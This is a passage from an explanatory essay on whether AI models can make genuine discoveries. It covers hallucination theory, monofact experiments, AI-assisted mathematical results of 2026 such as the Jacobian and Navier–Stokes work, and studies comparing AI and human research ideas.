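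Suppose there are at most K true statements and U unseen ones. Any particular unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/U. If a model can produce even one unseen statement, that statement is false with probability at least 1 − K/U, so the model almost certainly hallucinates. Conversely, every statement in the training data is true by assumption, so a model that hallucinates must be innovating.

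With a thousand true statements and a billion unseen ones, an innovating model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of never producing a falsehood. A related result implies a probability of at least 99% that at least 99.99% of its unseen output is false. Giving up calibration does not help, because if the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it concentrates on a few, it cannot pick out the true ones.

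Das and Srivastava also trained very simple models, which choose each word based on the few words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of output that was not in the training data closely tracked the share that judges said could not be a review. This is a weak test of the theory, because a text can pass as a review without being true, and large language models are far more sophisticated.

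Some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others, and science would be nearly hopeless if they weren't. In 1986, for example, no publication stated that fish oil helps with Raynaud's syndrome or that it cures stammering, but a researcher had good reason to think the first more likely.

### Discoveries at the frontier

Uzunoglu and colleagues build this difference into the theory by dividing statements into three groups according to how likely they are to be true given the training data. The fish-oil case can illustrate all three groups.

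| Group | Chance of being true, given the data | Example from 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Settled, because the data contain it | Fish oil makes blood thinner |
| Frontier | Between two limits, α and β | Fish oil helps with Raynaud's syndrome |
| Arbitrary | Close to zero | Fish oil cures stammering |

In this theory, a *discovery* is a true statement that the training data do not contain. Almost all discoveries come from the frontier, but so do many hallucinations. Let γ be the average chance of being true among the frontier statements that a model generates, counting each in proportion to how often the model generates it. Then

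expected discoveries ÷ expected frontier hallucinations = γ/(1 − γ),

which lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). Uzunoglu and colleagues call this the *discovery–hallucination exchange rate*.

Suppose that frontier statements in some field have between a 10% and a 30% chance of being true. A model will then produce between one discovery for every nine frontier hallucinations and three for every seven. It can improve this exchange rate by favouring the more probable conjectures, but no training method can raise the rate above three to seven without more information. The rate is better in a field where β is close to 1, but most conjectures there are safe and incremental.

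The number of discoveries also depends on how often the model goes beyond its data. As in the Kalai–Vempala bound, this is tied to the monofact rate, the share of training examples whose facts occur only once. Leaving out some terms that are usually small, the expected share of discoveries in the model's output lies between a floor and a ceiling:

ceiling = β × (monofact rate + calibration error)

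floor = α × (1 − leakage) × (monofact rate − calibration error)

*Leakage* is the share of the model's unseen statements that are arbitrary, meaning outside the frontier. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.3, the monofact rate is 0.20, the calibration error is 0.02, and leakage is 0.5. The ceiling is 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.066, and the floor is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.009, so we would expect between 9 and 66 discoveries among 1,000 generated statements. At the floor, the 9 discoveries would come with 81 false statements from the frontier and 90 arbitrary statements, nearly all false.

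In the earlier theory, monofacts were only a source of error. Here they are also a sign that there is more to discover about the subject than the data contain. If the monofact rate were zero and the model perfectly calibrated, both limits would be close to zero.

The formulas cannot yet predict how many discoveries a real model will make because, as Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge, α and β are hard to estimate. Both limits also rest on the strong assumption that the model never gives a frontier statement the same probability as an observed one. A model could easily give a plausible conjecture the same probability as an obscure recorded fact.

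### Experiments on materials and DNA

To test whether monofacts lead to discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues further trained two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model had to name the exact material, given a set of chemical elements, some target properties and the geometry of a crystal without the identities of its atoms. One example listed iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony, and the answer was MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆. The training materials came from a November 2024 version of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in a version from September 2025. Both models have earlier knowledge cutoffs.

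The other task concerned regulatory DNA, which affects how active genes are. The model had to find the single edit to a 200-base sequence that would change the sequence's activity by specified amounts in three types of human cell. For this task, the researchers held out random examples from a dataset published in October 2024, also after both cutoffs.

For each task they built training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. They measured rarity by kind and did not count repeated facts. A material was a monofact if no other material in the training set contained the same set of elements, and a DNA sequence was a monofact if it shared at most 150 bases with any other. The models first learned to give answers directly, then trained on worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, which had been given the answers.

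In both tasks and for both models, the number of correct answers rose with the monofact rate. Given 16 attempts per material, the fully trained gpt-oss-20b found the right answer in 21.3% of cases at a monofact rate of zero and 27.8% at a rate of 100%. So monofacts helped, but the model reached most of that success rate even with none in this training set.

Letting the model reason for longer raised its success at every monofact rate, and success still rose with the monofact rate. After three or five passes through the same training data, success no longer rose with the monofact rate, but calibration error did. This fits the theory, because calibration error lowers the floor. Repeated passes helped when monofacts were rare, but a single pass worked best when they were common.

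On held-out materials from the same 2024 database, both discoveries and hallucinations rose with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts. On the later materials, between 98% and 99% of the output was unseen at every monofact rate, and discoveries increased by replacing hallucinations. This is better than the theory predicts, but it does not directly confirm the theory, because the later materials contained a noticeably different mix of elements. The researchers note that the ceiling need not apply when the test data differ from the training data in this way.

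They also checked whether variety was the cause by drawing 10,000 examples from 5,000 element sets at every monofact rate. Success still rose with the monofact rate. But a higher rate also means more examples of each set that appears more than once. At a rate of zero, all 5,000 sets have two examples each. At 40%, 4,000 sets have one example each and the other 1,000 have six. Some of the improvement could therefore come from training on more examples of a few sets.

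The ability to discover did not transfer between subjects by itself. Models trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, and the monofact rate in the DNA data made no difference. For models trained on both DNA and materials, a higher monofact rate in the DNA data generally helped with materials, though not at every step. At the highest rate, these models slightly outperformed models trained on materials alone.

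### What exact recovery leaves untested

These experiments counted an answer as correct only if it matched the recorded one. This rule made scoring objective and kept persuasive but wrong answers from earning credit. It also counted every other answer as a hallucination, even though a different material might have the requested properties or a different DNA edit might have the requested effect, so the true rate of useful answers could be higher than the reported rate.

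In another respect the test was easier than research, because the model was given the crystal geometry of the material it had to identify, which a chemist looking for an unknown material would not have. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that success at the highest monofact rate fell from 27.8% to 20.6% without the geometry, and to 13.9% when the model was given only the elements. The improvement from monofacts was about the same with and without the geometry, so the geometry does not explain the trend. But people had still chosen the elements and the target properties, so the model did not have to find a gap.

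The test with 16 attempts also does not measure whether the model could help choose among its answers. When the model was given only the elements, its 16 answers contained nearly 14 different formulas on average. For 100 materials, that is about 1,370 candidates, of which about 14 are the recorded answers. The examiners could pick those out because they had the answer key, which a laboratory deciding which candidates to make would not have.

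### Sutton's missing step

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks this choice is the main thing plain generative AI lacks. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his argument, which begins with an old joke about a paper whose good parts are not novel and whose novel parts are not good. He argues that when a model's output is good, the reason is usually the material it learned from. Truly novel output goes beyond that material, and on factual questions people call this hallucination.

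Sutton describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system has to produce different options, find out which ones work, and keep using those. He finds the same process in evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. He writes that if the value of a novelty goes unrecognised, "it flickers away and is lost". A language model produces plenty of variation, but without evaluation a valuable idea is no more likely to survive than a worthless one.

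The three steps also fit Le Verrier's two planets. His proposals were the variation, and observers evaluated them by searching with telescopes. Astronomers kept Neptune and eventually discarded Vulcan, although Le Verrier never stopped believing in it.

Das and Srivastava reach a similar view from the theory of hallucination. They suggest in *Innovation* that hallucination results from innovation without feedback on meaning, and that models given such feedback might hallucinate less while still innovating. The frontier theory helps explain why, because its exchange rate depends on what the training data imply, and a test adds information that was not in those data. If two of ten frontier conjectures pass a test, a laboratory can keep those two and drop the other eight, although the model could not have told them apart.

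Sutton's criticism applies only to models that do not evaluate their output as they run. He accepts that systems with an additional source of evaluation can be truly creative. His examples include AlphaGo, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level, and the programming tool Claude Code. Moves in Go can be judged by how they change the chance of winning, and programs by whether they pass their tests. The discoveries that models have made with verifiers therefore support his account. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how far this approach extends beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

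### Can a model evaluate its own output?

A language model can read its own answer and criticise it, so Sutton's missing step might not require anything outside the model. How well this works depends on the kind of claim. For example, checking the two prime factors of a large number by multiplying them is much easier than finding them. In mathematics, theorems follow from premises the model already has, so careful checking can show whether a claim is true without any new observation. The model can still make mistakes in checking, so a separate proof checker is more reliable.

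Existing evidence can also be enough to reject an empirical claim. Le Verrier could tell without new observations that the doctor's black dot did not explain Mercury's orbit, because he already knew that the dot's mass was too small. A model that checks each of its claims against the information it already has could catch similar errors.

But self-criticism cannot replace an experiment when the evidence leaves a question open. In the earlier example of a field where frontier conjectures have between a 10% and a 30% chance of being true, a perfect judge with access only to the training data would select conjectures from the top of that range. If a laboratory tested 100 of them, about 30 would be true, compared with about 10 from the bottom of the range. That would save a lot of work, but the judge could not tell in advance which ones would fail.

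Current models have often disagreed with scientists about how novel a hypothesis or research question is. They might be better at judging truth than novelty, but a model that judges its own output is likely to have the same misconceptions that produced it. Some models have internal signals that they don't know something, though these signals have too little effect on their answers.

Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment could be extended to measure this directly. The model would generate 16 formulas, then choose one without seeing the answer key. If it chose the recorded material much more often than a random pick would, it could do part of the evaluation itself. The same test could show whether a separate model, trained on different data, chooses better.

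A correct judgement is useful only if something preserves it. An ordinary chatbot does not update its parameters after a conversation, so a good idea and the reasons for keeping it can disappear when the conversation ends. A surrounding program can save the best results and return them to the model, as the bin-packing system did. Sutton wants systems that themselves keep learning from what they find, but The Decoder notes that today's neural networks often overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new.

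## Solving open problems that people have posed

In February 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) why language models had memorised nearly all of human knowledge without making one new connection that led to a discovery, as Swanson had with fish oil. A moderately intelligent person with the same memory, he said, would notice when two known facts suggested a cure. The blog's reply repeated a quip from 2023, that models probably had made discoveries and people just hadn't asked them, but conceded that this was now less clear. Around the same time, the AI researcher Cole Wyeth claimed more broadly that language models had never done anything important, proved a theorem that anyone cared about or contributed a new insight to any science.

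Within two years, events in mathematics had made Wyeth's claim false. The quip was partly right, because models found new things when people asked for them. Patel's question about connections that nobody asked for is harder to answer.

### Proposals and a checker

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, is the bin-packing system that Duede and Friedman credit with a discovery. Its best-known mathematical result concerns *cap sets*, which are sets of points with no three in a line, chosen from an n-dimensional grid in which each coordinate has one of three values. The problem is to find the largest possible cap set. In eight dimensions, the largest known had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

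The language model wrote short functions that gave each point a priority, and a fixed program added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The functions that produced the most points then served as examples for the next round, as in the bin-packing work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (May 2025) used the same loop with stronger models and longer programs. One of its programs multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

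The loop needs a score that rises as the proposals improve, but a partial proof has no obvious score. Later systems therefore relied on models that could reason through a long argument, and often on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind, because Lean can't.

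Progress is not guaranteed to be rapid even when results are easy to check. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including chess engines, data compression and matrix multiplication. A program can score the results of most of these efforts automatically, but none had clearly accelerated by August 2026. METR calls this a puzzle and suggests several possible reasons, including that AI companies keep their best improvements secret.

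### Erdős problems, solved and already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the announcement.

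Papers had already solved the ten problems, though Bloom's list did not record the solutions. Finding those papers was useful because specialists cannot use an answer they have overlooked. But the episode showed how easily people can mistake a search result for a discovery when their only evidence that a problem is open is its status on a list.

In December 2025, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human input, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. He said the solution used techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry than the usual ones. Schmitt's paper labels each paragraph as the work of a person or a model and links to the prompts, so readers can trace where the ideas came from, which few later announcements made possible.

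An AI disproved a more famous Erdős conjecture in May 2026. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if we place n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved this without any special mathematical software. Another AI had written the prompt, which described the conjecture and asked for a proof or a disproof. Mathematicians believed the conjecture was true, but the model tried to disprove it and built a counterexample with tools from algebra and number theory.

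This case is hard to explain as retrieval. The literature contained the tools, but experts had concluded that the opposite answer was correct. Only a month earlier, Bloom had included the problem in a list of the ten most important Erdős problems.

METR also counted solutions to problems on five older lists, such as mathematician Stephen Smale's from 1998. As of August, AI had helped solve three of these problems in 2026. One was whether every group, a basic structure in algebra, has a property called soficity. OpenAI's Astra model constructed a group that lacks it. METR considers three solutions weak evidence that mathematics as a whole has sped up, but even one is enough to refute Wyeth.

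### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes some numbers, such as the three coordinates of a point, and computes new ones from them using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The Jacobian conjecture stated that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it everywhere.

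Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. Several well-known mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain errors. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place:

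(0, 0, −0.25), (1, −1.5, 6.5) and (−1, 1.5, 6.5) all go to (−0.25, 0, 0).

The map sends all three points to the same output, so no other map can undo it. Anyone can check this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirms it with Isabelle, another proof-checking program. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.

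The counterexample came without an explanation. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, worked out an explanation for his own understanding in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. But as long as the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and one can still tell which root belonged to which polynomial. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally. The remaining step is to find a three-dimensional slice of this picture that ordinary coordinates can describe. One kind of slice works, though Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric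 reason why.

Mathematicians disagreed about how impressive the discovery was. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* quotes Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, who was unimpressed because there are many polynomials and machines are good at checking them. Tao's arithmetic counts against this view. For a map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all vanish, and there are far fewer coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would be very unlikely to succeed. The model must have narrowed the search somehow, or had help narrowing it.

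How much help the model had is unclear. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem to Alpöge. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes the model as working alone, but the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that a one-line prompt would not have been enough. An OpenAI researcher said that an internal version of the company's Codex model had independently found essentially the same map.

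Blumberg also argued that the counterexample revealed almost nothing, whereas a proof explains why something is true. This was fair when the formula first appeared, but within four days others had found an infinite family of similar maps and a geometric explanation. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, then constructed counterexamples in every higher dimension. Gao says that the main idea was his own and that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing.

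### Fluids that blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could show whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a *blowup*. The institute listed four statements, and proving any one of them would settle the question. In two of them the motion stays smooth, and in the other two it can blow up under a smooth outside force.

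Most researchers were using computer simulations to look for a blowup, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach. As Tao (2026) describes it, they start with a smooth flow and add a small disturbance at a much finer scale. The larger flow amplifies the disturbance until it dominates and in turn amplifies a still finer one. An endless series of such layers can produce infinite speed in a finite time. The difficulty was that the outside force needed to drive all the layers together was not smooth.

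Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University pursued this approach with several AI models. By late August 2026 they had a proof, checked in Lean, that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster said the first proof a model produced was the most horrendous he had ever read.

OpenAI then heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. The rumour overstated what Alpöge and Buckmaster had done, but it prompted the company to try a new internal model on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the procedure:

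1. Staff gave the four Navier–Stokes statements to separate groups of agents, which could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. Other groups worked on different problems.
2. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations with no outside force, in about 50 hours.
3. Staff judged that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
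4. Staff used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

Most of the search therefore took place before Lean checked the result. The agents had to judge which partial arguments were worth pursuing, and people stepped in to redirect them. In mathematics, at least, models can do some of the evaluation that Sutton considers the missing step.

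The source of the central idea became part of a dispute over credit. Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the work he and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's products. OpenAI denies that any of its staff or agents saw that work before its release. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely and points out that the proofs differ significantly.

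Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both groups relied heavily on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called those two the heroes of the story. The new step was to build the cascade so that the force stayed smooth, which was very hard, but people had already identified it as the missing step.

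In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster went further and proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. They also wrote a human-readable version of the corresponding Euler proof with Matei Coiculescu. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both relied heavily on AI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

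In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and is off by only about 38,000. If Riemann was right, there is a limit on how large such errors can become, even for numbers too large to check.

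A model first made progress on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026, when an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed, and it never proved the hypothesis. But it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic describes this result as an unintended by-product. Claude was sceptical of it at first, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

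In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says the work showed that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". Of these results, this is the best example of a model choosing its own question, since nobody had asked Claude for a better percentage. But number theorists had been increasing that percentage for decades, and Claude drew on their methods. Claude moved from one posed question to another, which takes judgement but differs from finding a gap that nobody had described.

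Alpöge announced a full proof on 20 November, again with Claude. He modelled it on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where mathematicians can use a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. The new proof replaces that technique with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Published accounts differ on who thought of the chain. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with working out how long it had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that his summary of its part of the argument might make no sense.

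He released only the Lean code, because the machine-written English draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code had 17 million lines, probably more Lean than people had ever written. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the code the next day with several checking programs. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines, which appeared five days after the first.

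In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Until people understand the Riemann proof, they can't say how much of it is new in that sense. Another proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, may offer a comparison, but mathematicians were still checking it in late November.

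### Results in bulk

Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by assuming that certain other problems are hard. One such assumption concerns 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis is that no method can lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis covers finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network, which takes about n³ steps.

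In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted both assumptions. It lowered the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. The new methods have little practical value, since an exponent of 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers. But many claims that other problems are hard rested on these assumptions and now need another basis.

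The same month, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. This rate is more informative than a list of successes because it includes the failures. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after posting them because of a sign error.

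| Result in 2026 | Who posed the question | Where the approach came from | What the model contributed | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | Erdős, 1946 | The model | A counterexample from number theory | Mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Kraus and Keller; Mathew suggested it | Unclear | An explicit map | Hand calculation, Lean, Isabelle |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | Number theorists | Earlier human research | A much better bound | Anthropic's mathematicians, Lean |
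| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | Clay Institute, 2000 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | A cascade with a smooth force | Lean |
| 3SUM and shortest paths, October | Computer scientists | The model, as far as is known | The original proof | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| OpenAI's 372 problems, October | Many people | The model, mostly from one prompt | Full or partial solutions | Lean for about 45% of the papers |
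| Riemann hypothesis, November | Riemann, 1859 | Stepanov's proof and Alpöge's steering | Crucial steps and most of the detail | Lean, several independent checkers |

These results show that models can do more than restate what people already know, and they meet the working definition of epistemically constructive novelty. Several also contradicted what most experts believed, so a tendency to repeat the training text can't explain them.

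These results are much weaker evidence that models can find gaps. People had posed every question in the table, and had often explained why it mattered and which approaches had failed. Models benefit from some of that work even when the prompt is very general. METR notes that discoveries from generic prompts can still depend on unseen expertise in choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution. OpenAI, for instance, had so many agents work on Navier–Stokes because its staff judged that the problem was within reach.

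### Programs that propose conjectures

Mathematicians have long used computers to generate conjectures, mostly without language models. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston began developing Graffiti, a program that generated conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points connected by lines. It stored many graphs with measurements of each and searched for inequalities between the measurements. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no direct connections among them. Fan Chung proved this in 1988.

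A program can generate endless true inequalities that nobody needs, so Graffiti kept a conjecture only if it passed two tests. It had to hold for every stored graph, and it had to give a tighter bound than all earlier conjectures for at least one of them. The second test removed conjectures that added no information but didn't assess whether the information mattered, so Fajtlowicz circulated the remaining conjectures and mathematicians decided which ones deserved a proof.

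Some language models now both propose statements and try to prove them. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia and colleagues (2024) gave a model only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic, and trained it to propose statements that were difficult for it but that it could still prove. Its conjectures became harder as it got better at proving them. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) similarly had a model propose statements in Lean that it could prove only occasionally, then try to prove them. This training made the model considerably better at proving statements that people had written.

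Both systems treat a conjecture as interesting if it is difficult for the current model. This is a sensible way to choose training problems, because a model learns little from problems that are trivial or hopeless. But a difficult statement need not be important, and these statements only had to be useful for training, whether or not they would interest a mathematician.

In July 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that people had tried to get machines to ask questions and that the results were "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". He said that famous problems are named after the people who posed them because asking the right question takes a brilliant mathematician. In the same interview he said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, which stopped being true within months. His view of machine-made questions may become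 outdated as quickly, but a proof checker couldn't confirm that it had. For example, after the Jacobian counterexample appeared, another model proposed a new conjecture to replace the old one. Lean could check a proof of the new conjecture, but its value depends on what mathematicians learn from working on it.

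## Proposing research ideas and hypotheses

Most sciences have no equivalent of a proof checker, which can settle whether a theorem holds. Experts can judge a new idea about language or disease from a written description, or researchers can spend months testing it. Researchers have evaluated models' ideas both ways and got different results.

### Expert ratings of ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from researchers. The team recruited 49 specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and paid each $300 to write one proposal. All the proposals were about prompting, or finding better ways to word a model's instructions, and each dealt with one of seven topics, such as social bias or factual accuracy.

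Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the AI proposals. For each topic, it read related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas. After software removed near-duplicates, the model expanded the remaining ideas into proposals and ranked them by pairwise comparison. A model rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in one style so that reviewers could not identify the AI proposals by their prose.

Seventy-nine reviewers then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A third set, which Si picked by hand from the model's output, averaged 5.81. The AI ideas scored slightly lower than the human ones for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

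The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared the ideas the model ranked highest, out of thousands of attempts, with fairly typical human ideas. In RQ-Bench, where the human questions came from highly cited papers, experts preferred the human questions. Reviewers also agreed only slightly more often than chance when separating the best ideas from the worst.

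### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ratings predicted how the ideas would turn out when people carried them out. The study randomly assigned 43 researchers to 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the assigned idea and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiment but not the proposed method. Another 58 reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

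| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

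Some of the fall may also reflect which ideas were in the sample. The AI ideas led the human ideas on expected effectiveness by only about 0.4 points across the whole 2024 study, but by 1.2 among the ideas that researchers carried out. If reviewers had overrated some of the AI ideas in this smaller sample, those ideas' scores would probably have dropped under any second review. This could account for up to about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the AI and human ideas' losses on effectiveness. It explains much less of the fall in novelty, because the AI ideas' lead in novelty was similar in both samples.

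The reviewers' comments suggest another reason. When they judged only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Once reviewers had results, they could see that another AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", barely improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy.

The AI proposals were also worse at staying within a budget. One impressed reviewers with its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages to judge a model's cultural sensitivity. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of substitution in six projects based on AI ideas and in none based on human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the scores of the AI ideas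 still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so we can learn little about current models from the scores. The finding about ratings is more likely to last. For both human and AI ideas, scores given before the work was done were mostly poor predictors of scores given afterward, so a panel's judgment that an idea is novel and exciting is only weak evidence that it will produce worthwhile results.

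### Ideas that were already in print

Reviewers can also mistake an old idea for a new one. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to presume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with the 2024 study's program. The other 14 were examples that researchers had published to show what their systems could do.

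For 12 of the 50 documents (24%), the experts found earlier work that matched the proposed method step by step or supplied a significant part of it, and the researchers behind that work confirmed the match. The figure was 36% when cases in which those researchers could not be reached were included. The confirmed cases included two of the four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. One of these, on measuring a model's uncertainty, closely followed a 2023 paper but renamed its parts, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

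The experts' instructions may have made them too suspicious, and in four cases the earlier authors thought the resemblance was much weaker than the experts did. More seriously, nobody checked human proposals with the same suspicion. People also reinvent published methods, so the study does not establish that models do it more often.

The model may have reached the same method without drawing on the particular paper, although the word "plagiarism" suggests copying. Either way, the idea isn't new to the field, and neither were GPT-5's ten "solutions" to Erdős problems. The program already had the model search for similar papers and compare them with its proposal, but this novelty check removed only about 1% of proposals.

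To see why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Given a disguised proposal and its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised the match about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source with an academic search engine, Claude succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. The main difficulty was therefore finding the right paper, and Zyskind's results suggest that newer systems with better search may do considerably better.

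### Co-Scientist

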